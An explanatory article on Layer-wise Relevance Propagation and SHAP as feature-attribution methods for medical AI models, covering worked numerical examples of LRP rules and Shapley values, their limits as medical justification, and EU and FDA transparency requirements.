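# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and SHAP as explanations of medical AI decisions

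## Feature attribution and why medicine asks for it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's features, which are inputs such as a pixel of a scan, a laboratory value, a symptom or an age. The result is a list of numbers, one per feature. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two methods for computing these numbers. LRP starts from the output of a neural network and passes it back through the network to the inputs. SHAP takes the difference between one patient's prediction and an average prediction and divides it among the features. Medical researchers use these methods because many current models involve far more arithmetic than a person could follow.

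A neural network might classify a digitised image of breast tissue as tumour, with a score of 0.97. The output may rest on a patch of crowded, dark nuclei or on a fold in the tissue near the edge, but a pathologist cannot tell which from the image, label and score alone. LRP adds a heatmap, an image in which colour shows the attribution of each pixel or region. In a common colour scheme, red marks pixels that raised the score for "tumour" and blue marks pixels that lowered it.

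A physician in intensive care has a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From the patient's age and a handful of laboratory values, a model predicts a 34% risk of death in hospital, again without an explanation. SHAP adds a bar chart that starts at the base value, the average prediction over a background group of patients, say 12%. Each bar adds or subtracts percentage points: lactate +14, age +7, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) +4 and platelet count −3, which brings the total to 34%. These figures are invented, but the features are realistic. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, lists age, lactate, kidney measures and coagulation measures among the predictors that studies most often highlighted.

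### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the features and the last holds the output. Each neuron in between multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which is passed to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient, while the activations vary from patient to patient.

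The fixed function is very often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the activations 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −4, and the constant is zero. The total is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −2 and the activation is 0. A small change in either input would then leave the activation at 0. Whether a weight matters therefore depends on the case, which is one reason why nobody can work out a network's behaviour from its weights alone.

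The last layer yields the prediction score, the number that the model outputs for one case. The raw score can be any positive or negative number, and developers usually convert it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the raw score. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.50, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. The first two points of score add 38 percentage points of probability, and the next two add 10. A feature that contributes half of the raw score does not contribute half of the probability, so it matters whether an attribution divides the score or the probability. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They use a score for which zero means maximal uncertainty, a positive value means that the structure is present, and a negative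 value means that it is absent. For a model that outputs probabilities, they subtract 0.5 first.

### One prediction, explained afterwards

Both methods are local, meaning they explain the prediction for one case, not the model's behaviour over all patients. They are also post hoc, meaning they run after training and do not change the model. Bach and colleagues stress that LRP needs no special training and no labels for individual pixels, so a researcher can apply it to a network that somebody else has already trained.

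LRP and SHAP both break the prediction score f(x) into a sum. In LRP, f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + …, where each R is the relevance of one input, meaning the share of the score assigned to it. In SHAP, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + …, where φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is the SHAP value of one feature.

What the two methods need from the model differs a good deal. LRP works layer by layer with the network's own weights and activations. SHAP in its general form needs only the ability to feed in inputs and collect outputs, which is why *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, classes it as "model-agnostic". A hospital that rents a risk model from a vendor could in principle compute SHAP values by querying the software many times. It could not run LRP without access to the network itself. (SHAP also has faster versions for particular types of model, and some of those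 do look inside.)

### What an attribution is not

Some models need no attribution. If a logistic regression combines five laboratory values, a clinician can print the five weights and redo the calculation by hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a deep network or a large collection of decision trees, it proposes a second, simpler model that approximates the first. This kind of post hoc explanation can misrepresent the original model, a risk that printing the weights of a logistic regression avoids. Many medical researchers prefer to avoid this problem. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, counts 34 that used an inherently interpretable model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, at least for comparison.

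An attribution describes the model's behavior and is not a causal explanation of what happens in the patient's body. In the sepsis example, +14 for lactate means that this patient's lactate level raised the model's prediction. Lactate often rises in sepsis because the circulation is failing. A drug that only lowered lactate would therefore lower the model's output too, but might not change the patient's chance of dying.

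Medical justification is different again, because it consists of reasons that a colleague can dispute. A pathologist might say that the nuclei are enlarged and the normal gland structure has gone, which meets the criteria for carcinoma. A heatmap shows only which places affected the score. If the red area covers a cluster of nuclei, it doesn't show whether their size, darkness or crowding raised the score. An attribution can also be accurate when the network's reason is bad. Suppose that most tumour slides in the training data carried an ink mark from the same laboratory and that the network came to rely on the ink. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. A heatmap that highlights the ink would correctly show what the network relied on, but it would not justify a diagnosis.

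### Four readers with different questions

*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts, lists several audiences: health professionals and patients who use a device, patients who receive care with it, and administrators, payors and governing bodies who make decisions about it. For LRP and SHAP, the readers who matter most are clinicians, patients and regulators, along with the developers who build the model.

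Developers ask whether the model relies on something it should not. One heatmap is hardly enough to answer that, so they look at attributions for many cases, and they have the training to understand how the numbers are calculated. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes that SHAP values pooled over many patients inform two safety documents in Britain's National Health Service. These are the hazard log, which records the ways in which software might harm patients, and the clinical safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

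A clinician must decide, often with little time, whether to act on a model's output for one patient, and usually has information that the model never received. In the principles, FDA and its partners support disclosing a model's "logic", meaning how it reached its output, because this helps people assess the output critically when they make decisions about care.

Patients tend to want to know why they received a result and what they can do about it. The second is a causal question, which an attribution does not answer, even though people can easily read a bar labelled "blood pressure +6" as causal. Most patients, like most clinicians, also have no training in machine learning.

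Regulators evaluate the device as a whole rather than single cases. They ask whether it is safe and effective for its stated purpose and whether its users will notice when it goes wrong. Attributions can be part of the evidence, along with test results from patients whose data the developer did not use for training.

### Origins and present use

Most of the researchers behind the 2015 paper that introduced LRP worked in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the Technical University and the Charité hospital, and one of them, Frederick Klauschen, is a pathologist. Bach and colleagues argued that a yes-or-no answer is of limited value when an expert also needs to know where something occurs. They hoped heatmaps would let experts check a classification and direct further analysis to promising regions. They named medical imaging as one application, but they tested the method on photographs,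 geometric shapes and handwritten digits.

Lundberg and Lee followed with SHAP in 2017 at the University of Washington, where both worked in computer science and Lee also worked in genome sciences. They showed that six existing methods, including LRP, produce explanations of the same additive form. They then argued that explanations of this form have the best claim to be fair when they use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

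In medical research on tabular data (laboratory values, questionnaires, patient records), SHAP is now often the default. In the sepsis review, 64 studies reported an explanation method, and SHAP was the most common. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found an explanation method in 22 studies, about a third of those it covered, and 21 of the 22 used SHAP, with a marked increase in 2025. SHAP was less common in palliative care, where 45 of the 61 studies that reported a method gave plain rankings of feature importance and only 9 used SHAP.

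For images, the most common method is usually Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from one of a network's late layers. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method, most commonly Grad-CAM, SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction). *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes a similar split in dementia research, with SHAP and LIME used mainly for tables and Grad-CAM and LRP for brain scans. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) also associates LRP with images and text. It is harder to establish how many medical studies use LRP, because it is not among the leading methods in any of these counts. Even in pathology, the field closest to LRP's origins, the entries for ovarian, prostate and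 skin cancer in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) include Grad-CAM, SHAP and several other methods but not LRP.

These counts cover research papers, not products in hospitals, and they overstate how often anyone explains a prediction for an individual patient, as in the bar chart above. The sepsis review found that most studies used their explanation method to rank features over the whole patient group, and few connected the result to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers research on how people respond to explanations, also found SHAP more common than Grad-CAM, with 17 studies to 7.

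### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for information that lets people interpret an output and check it, but none of the texts in the table below requires LRP, SHAP or any other particular method. The EU's AI Act treats an AI-enabled medical device as high-risk if an outside assessor, called a notified body, has to examine it, and Article 13 obliges the makers of high-risk systems to let users interpret the output. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed that duty for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duty may also change, because the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the Act's requirements are limited because existing device law already gives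 equal protection, as Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only for a separate list of systems that leaves out most diagnostic devices. In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) makes explanation one of the tests for whether software counts as a device. Software that analyses a medical image, including a pathology image, remains a device, according to Innolitics' transcript of the document, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software that works from laboratory results can escape that status if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm, its data and its validation, and accepts alternatives. It does not accept that clinicians have time for such a review in urgent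 decisions, so a sepsis model that guides urgent treatment would remain a device even if it came with a chart explaining its output. FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finalise it within twelve months.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it cover medical devices? | Status |
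| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Output that users such as hospitals can interpret, with instructions for use | Yes, if a notified body must assess them | Applies to devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, for the affected person, of the system's role in a decision | Only if the system is on the Annex III list, which includes emergency patient triage | High-risk rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027 |
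| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person is interacting with an AI system | Yes, where people interact with the device directly | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| US, Canadian and British transparency principles | The model's logic, when it is available and easy to understand | Yes | Considerations from June 2024, not duties |
| FDA guidance on decision support | A basis for each recommendation that clinicians can review | It settles which software is a device | Final since January 2026, not binding |

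## How LRP passes a prediction back through a network

LRP starts with the whole prediction score at the output neuron and splits it among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then splits each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The share that a hidden neuron or input receives is its relevance, measured in the same units as the score. For example, if a network gives a slide a raw score of 5 for "tumour", a pixel with relevance 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the 5.

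Bach and colleagues define the method by a requirement called conservation. The total relevance has to be the same in every layer:

f(x) = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the inputs

"On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation" defines LRP as a set of constraints, not an algorithm. Any way of dividing the score that satisfies the constraints counts as LRP, so two LRP methods can give the same input different shares of the score.

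Conservation alone permits some poor explanations, as Bach and colleagues show with a model that adds up one term per feature. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose the terms are +4 for a high lactate level and −1 for a normal platelet count, so the score is 3. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign, gives lactate 2.4 and the platelet count 0.6. The total is right, but the explanation lists the platelet count as evidence for the prediction even though it lowered the score. This formula gives every feature the same sign as the score, so no feature can count against a prediction. Using the original terms, +4 and −1, as the relevances also gives a total of 3. Since both divisions satisfy conservation, a propagation rule, the formula for dividing a neuron's relevance, needs some further justification.

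### The basic rule

The natural choice is to divide each neuron's relevance in proportion to what the neurons below contributed to it. When the network computes its prediction, a neuron i with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Leaving out the constant for now, neuron j receives the total zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ, and the fraction of it that came from neuron i is aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ. On the way back, LRP gives neuron i the same fraction of j's relevance. These fractions add up to 1, so no relevance disappears between j and the layer below. Since neuron i usually feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each:

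Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

This is the basic rule, which researchers often write as LRP-0. A contribution with the opposite sign to the total gets a negative fraction, so the rule includes the signs missing from the incorrect formula above. ReLU does not appear in the rule because it has one input and one output, so all the relevance at its output passes to its input.

Convolutional layers also just multiply and add, so the same rule works for them. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in a small window, need a separate rule. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) assigns all of the relevance to the neuron that had the largest value in each window.

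### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, which could stand for the darkness of two patches on a slide. It has two hidden neurons and one output, the raw score for "tumour":

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The output received 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. Its relevance is 5, so the basic rule assigns (6/5) × 5 = 6 to h₁ and (−1/5) × 5 = −1 to h₂.

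One layer down, h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a total of 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. h₂ lowers the score and x₂ reduces h₂, so x₂ raises the score along this path and its share is positive. Adding the two paths, x₁ gets 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂ gets 4 + 1 = 5.

If relevance passes only along positive contributions and everything else stays the same, h₁ gets all 5, because only h₁ contributed positively to the output. h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so x₁ gets 1.67 and x₂ gets 3.33. Both explanations add up to 5 and describe the same prediction by the same network, but x₁ now accounts for a third of the score, whereas it had no relevance before.

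### What the other rules repair

The basic rule is unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If x₂ in the example rises from 2 to 3.9, h₂ receives 2 from x₁ and −1.95 from x₂, so its activation is only 0.05. The score is 9.75, and the rule assigns all of it to x₂. If x₂ rises slightly more, to 4.1, h₂ switches off. The score rises only to 10.2, but the relevance of x₁ jumps from 0 to 2 and that of x₂ drops from 9.75 to 8.2. Under the positive-only rule, the same change raises the relevance of x₁ only from 1.99 to 2.00.

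*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that the basic rule can jump like this whenever a ReLU neuron switches on or off, while the positive-only rule stays continuous there. The paper also measures the effect on VGG-16, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. Random noise far too faint to see changed the basic rule's map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06 to 0.11%.

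A total close to zero can also produce huge values. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 2 and −1.99, the total is 0.01 and the basic rule assigns 200 and −199. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.01, the two values become 100 and −99.5, which now add up to 0.5 because ε has absorbed half of the relevance. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

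Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule as a way to get stability without this leak. It handles the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β·(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

The superscripts mark positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, usually written z⁺. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 also includes the negative parts, which receive negative relevance when the neuron's own relevance is positive.

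Gibaru and Nyiri point out that this rule requires every neuron to have received both positive and negative contributions, a condition the literature on it leaves unstated. In the example, h₁ received only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = −1, h₁ has a relevance of 10 but the standard formula passes on 20, so the inputs' relevance totals 15 although the score is 5. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by using only the sign that is present at such a neuron.

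The gamma rule, from work by Montavon and colleagues in 2019, lies between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. It gives positive weights extra influence by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. This form assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after ReLU.

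The table shows all five rules applied to the original case, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. It uses an ε of 1, far larger than anyone would choose in practice, to make the leak visible. The alpha-beta row includes Gibaru and Nyiri's repair.

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
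| Positive-only | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 10 | −5 | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |

The relevance of x₁ ranges from −6.67 to 1.67, so the same patch could be blue, colourless or red on a heatmap, even with the same network and slide.

### What the biases absorb

A neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its total, also receives a share of its relevance. If a neuron received 1 and 2 from the layer below and its bias is 1, the total is 4, and a quarter of its relevance belongs to the bias. Bach and colleagues allow this share to stay with the bias or to be spread over the neurons below. Arras and colleagues spread it, along with the share of ε, so the relevance of the words in their documents adds up to the full score. Others treat the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. Conservation then holds if the relevance of these extra neurons is counted, but the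 heatmap shows only the part of the score that reached the pixels.

The share of the score that reaches the pixels can be small. In Gibaru and Nyiri's tests on VGG-16, the biases absorbed on average 92% of the score under the basic rule and 16% under the positive-only rule. About half of the relevance in the basic rule's pixel maps was negative, with the sign alternating from one pixel to the next, so the values largely cancelled out.

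### Why practitioners mix rules

These results seem to favor the positive-only rule for images, but its maps can be almost the same for different classes. Gibaru and Nyiri made a map for each of the two classes that VGG-16 ranked highest for a photograph. Under the positive-only rule, the two maps ranked the pixels almost identically, with a correlation that rounds to 1.00. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 did no better, while the correlation for the basic rule was 0.76. A pathologist who asks why a network chose one carcinoma subtype over another would learn very little from two nearly identical maps.

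Practitioners therefore often use different rules in different layers. Near the output, where the network weighs the evidence for one class against another, they use the basic or epsilon rule to keep the classes distinct. In the lower layers, where many contributions nearly cancel, they use a rule that favours positive contributions to suppress noise. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) saw strong noise in image networks but none in language models, so they apply the gamma rule only to image networks and use the epsilon rule elsewhere. If a caption gives only "LRP" as the method, readers cannot tell which rules produced the map.

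### Relevance is neither a gradient nor an outline

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. In the example, the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. Arras and colleagues use a photograph of a car to explain how gradients differ from LRP. A gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, whereas LRP shows what makes it a car at all. The gradient analysis they compare with LRP rates each input by its squared gradient. This gives 0 and 6.25 here, and the total has no fixed relation to the score of 5.

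Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 × 1 = 0 and 2.5 × 2 = 5, the same result as the basic rule. They match because, in every layer of a ReLU network, the basic rule gives each neuron j the relevance aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's activation aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the activation is the score and the gradient is 1. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the basic rule passes neuron i in the layer below the amount (aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × zⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. Summed over the active neurons j, these amounts equal aᵢ times Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, and by the chain rule Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the gradient with respect to aᵢ. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the inputs.

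Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP's basic rule gives the same result as a well-known gradient method in networks built from linear, ReLU and max-pooling neurons. In these networks, any difference between LRP and that method must come from LRP's other rules.

Because of this equality, a relevance of 0 for x₁ means that a small change in x₁ leaves the score unchanged: it raises the score through h₁ and lowers it by the same amount through h₂. Setting x₁ to 0 is a larger change, and it would lower the score from 5 to 4. SHAP, which compares larger changes, gives yet another answer for this network.

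Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction between gradients and attributions on a network trained to imitate a simplified weather model. Because the model's equations are known, they could calculate what a correct gradient and a correct attribution should look like. They concluded that the two kinds of method measure different things and are not competing estimates of one true explanation.

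A heatmap is also easy to mistake for a segmentation, which outlines a structure in an image. A segmentation network typically learns from images in which people have labelled individual pixels, and a pathologist can check whether its outline follows the nucleus. On an LRP heatmap, a pixel is red because it raised the score, whether or not it lies in a tumour.

In an experiment with geometric shapes, Bach and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to tell images with polygons from images without them. Pixels on polygons came out yellow to red and pixels on circles pale blue, as one would hope. But the colour extended past the shapes' edges because the classifier used image features up to 36 pixels wide. Measuring a polygon by its red area would therefore have overestimated its size.

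### Attempts to derive the rules

So far the case for each rule is that it seems reasonable and behaves well. In 2017 Montavon and colleagues offered a firmer basis, deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight-line formula around a chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ gᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient at x̃. If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the score is approximately a sum of one term per input, which is what an attribution requires. Bach and colleagues considered doing this for a whole network at once, but saw that the root point closest to an image may look identical to it to a human viewer, in which case the difference between the two would explain nothing.

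Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, where root points are easy to find. For example, suppose h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. One root point is (0, 0). Moving from there to the actual values adds 2 through x₁ and −1 through x₂, and the basic rule divides the relevance of h₂ in those proportions. Another root point keeps x₂ at 2 and lowers x₁ to 0.5, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Only x₁ differs from its actual value there, so x₁ gets all the relevance, as it does under the positive-only rule.

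Each rule thus contains an implicit comparison with a root point. Choosing a rule means choosing a root point, and the derivation doesn't determine which one to use. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Li and colleagues that the comparison points implied by existing rules ignore either the network's weights or the features of the case, and that using a different point changes which evidence the map shows as contributing to the prediction.

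Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules from an optimisation problem instead. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow into each hidden neuron must equal the flow out of it, and the flow at the output must equal the score. Many flows meet these conditions, so they choose the one whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of a reference, a set of numbers on the connections taken from the network's own computation. They define closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another, and prove that exactly one flow is closest. Using the signed contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ as the reference gives the basic rule, using only the positive contributions gives the positive-only rule, and using a weighted mix gives the alpha-beta rule.

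The result puts the rules in one framework and makes conservation a condition of the problem. It is a weaker justification than it may sound, because the minimum distance is always zero. The optimal flow therefore copies the proportions of the reference, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one reference over another. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge this and add that the theorem does not guarantee an explanation faithful to the network.

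The framework led to a new rule, which compares whole flows rather than the proportions at each neuron. Suppose two hidden neurons receive equal contributions from an input and pass contributions of 4 and 1 to an output of 5. Ordinary LRP uses only the last step and assigns them relevance of 4 and 1. The new rule balances both steps and assigns 3.33 and 1.67. On VGG-16, the new rule took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for the positive-only rule, and did worse on the paper's faithfulness test.

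### What transformers require

All of the rules above assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, a type of network now common in image analysis as well as in language models, violate that assumption. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. For every pair of patches, it computes an attention weight that determines how much of one patch's content, called its "value", goes to the other. The network multiplies the value by this weight, and both vary from image to image.

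Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the result, 2, has relevance 2. Multiplying gradient by input assigns a relevance of 2 to each factor, which doubles the total to 4. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance equally and assigns 1 to each factor.

The attention weights themselves come from softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. If all N inputs are zero, every output is still 1/N, which no input can account for. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias and let it absorb relevance. Their rule, which comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input, is

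Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where sᵢ is the i-th output of softmax and R′ is the relevance of the outputs. Inputs of 1 and 0 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 0.27 and the hidden bias absorbs 0.73. Earlier versions forced the inputs to take everything, which Achtibat and colleagues say can make the numbers blow up.

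Those earlier versions date back at least to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to rank the attention units of a transformer but did not carry relevance down to the inputs. A 2022 version by Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the content of the patches, and the explanation leaves out why the network attended to one patch and not another. AttnLRP also sends relevance to the quantities from which the network computes the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines this difference. In practice, the computation takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, applies a transformer version of the epsilon rule in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient.

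*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations have not assigned relevance to position, meaning where a patch or word stands. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid writing new rules for every network design. It applies LRP to the individual operations that deep-learning software records when it runs a network, so the rules don't depend on how the designer grouped those operations into layers.

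Nishankar and colleagues use a similar approach for vision transformers that progressively merge patches, a design that AttnLRP does not cover. They reduce these networks to four kinds of operation: fixed linear steps, products of two varying quantities, normalisations, and rearrangements. Each kind has one rule that conserves relevance, but a network with a fundamentally different operation needs an additional rule.

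They also extended AttnLRP to five of these networks in the obvious way, without such rules, and found that the relevance deep in the network either fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects and scored well on the usual tests of location. A heatmap can therefore look right even when relevance is not conserved, so developers have to check the totals.

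### Reading red and blue on a medical heatmap

Blue on a tumour heatmap marks whatever lowered the score under the chosen rule. This could be healthy tissue, but it could also be inflammation that the network associates with a different diagnosis, or a scanning artefact. An uncoloured area is not necessarily normal either, because its contributions may have cancelled, as those of x₁ did. Colour schemes also vary, so readers need to check the legend first. Bach and colleagues, for example, used green for values near zero in their shapes experiment.

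The strength of a colour is usually relative to the image. Bach and colleagues divide every pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the map, so the strongest pixel always has full colour. A slide with a raw score of 8 and one with a score of 0.2 can then look equally alarming. They warn that this scaling can amplify noise when the structure is absent altogether, and suggest dividing by the largest value over a whole set of images when the aim is to show how the classifier decided. A clinician comparing two patients, or two scans of one patient, needs maps on such a common scale.

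Bright spots can also attract more attention than their share of the score justifies. Twenty vivid pixels with a relevance of 0.05 each contribute 1 in total, half as much as a thousand pale pixels with 0.002 each.

If the developer used the positive-only rule, the map of a slide with a positive score can't have any blue pixels, no matter how much of the tissue counted against the diagnosis. The lack of blue therefore doesn't show that all the evidence supported the diagnosis.

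## How SHAP divides the distance from an average prediction

LRP divides the whole prediction score among the inputs, whereas SHAP divides only the score's distance from the base value. SHAP uses a rule from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to determine how much each person should get when several people earn a sum together.

### Sharing a joint payoff

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds, her marginal contribution, depends on who else is there. A surgeon adds little without an anaesthetist and a great deal with one. Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average this over every possible order:

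φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, S runs over all groups that do not include player i, and the value function v gives the payoff v(S) that group S would earn by itself. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is i's marginal contribution to S. For example, three players can arrive in six orders. Player A comes first in two and last in two, so joining nobody and joining both others each have a weight of 1/3. A joins B alone in one order and C alone in another, so each of these cases has a weight of 1/6.

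Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in two games combined is the sum of her shares in each.

Chen and colleagues point out that a prediction model differs from this kind of game. A company can open with half its staff, but most models need a value for every feature and cannot run on lactate alone. Someone therefore has to choose a rule, called the value function in SHAP, for what the model predicts when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average prediction over cases that share the known values, but most software fills in the unknown features from background patients and ignores any correlation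 with the known ones. The value function gives the base value when no features are known and the patient's prediction when all of them are. The features are the players, and the payoff they share is the difference between these two values.

### High lactate and low blood pressure

In this invented example, a model predicts the risk of death in intensive care from two features, lactate and blood pressure. The patient has high lactate and low blood pressure.

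| Known features | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| High lactate | 20% |
| Low blood pressure | 15% |
| Both | 45% |

If lactate comes first, it raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 30 points, from 15% to 45%. Its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 15 points. The two SHAP values add up to 35 points, the distance from 10% to 45%.

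Alone, lactate adds 10 points and blood pressure adds 5. Together they add 35, so 20 points come from their interaction. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally, which brings lactate to 20 points and blood pressure to 15.

The axioms force this equal split. The payoff of 35 breaks up into three smaller games: one worth 10 that needs only lactate, one worth 5 that needs only blood pressure, and one worth 20 that needs both. Blood pressure is a null player in the first game, so lactate gets all 10, and blood pressure likewise gets all 5 in the second. In the third, neither player can earn anything without the other, so symmetry and efficiency give them 10 each. By additivity, we can then add up each player's shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the general proof, which follows the same steps because any game breaks up into all-or-nothing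 games like these, one for each possible group of players.

The equal split is therefore a convention about fairness and contains no information about sepsis. A physician who thinks that low blood pressure makes high lactate dangerous has no reason to accept the split as a medical statement.

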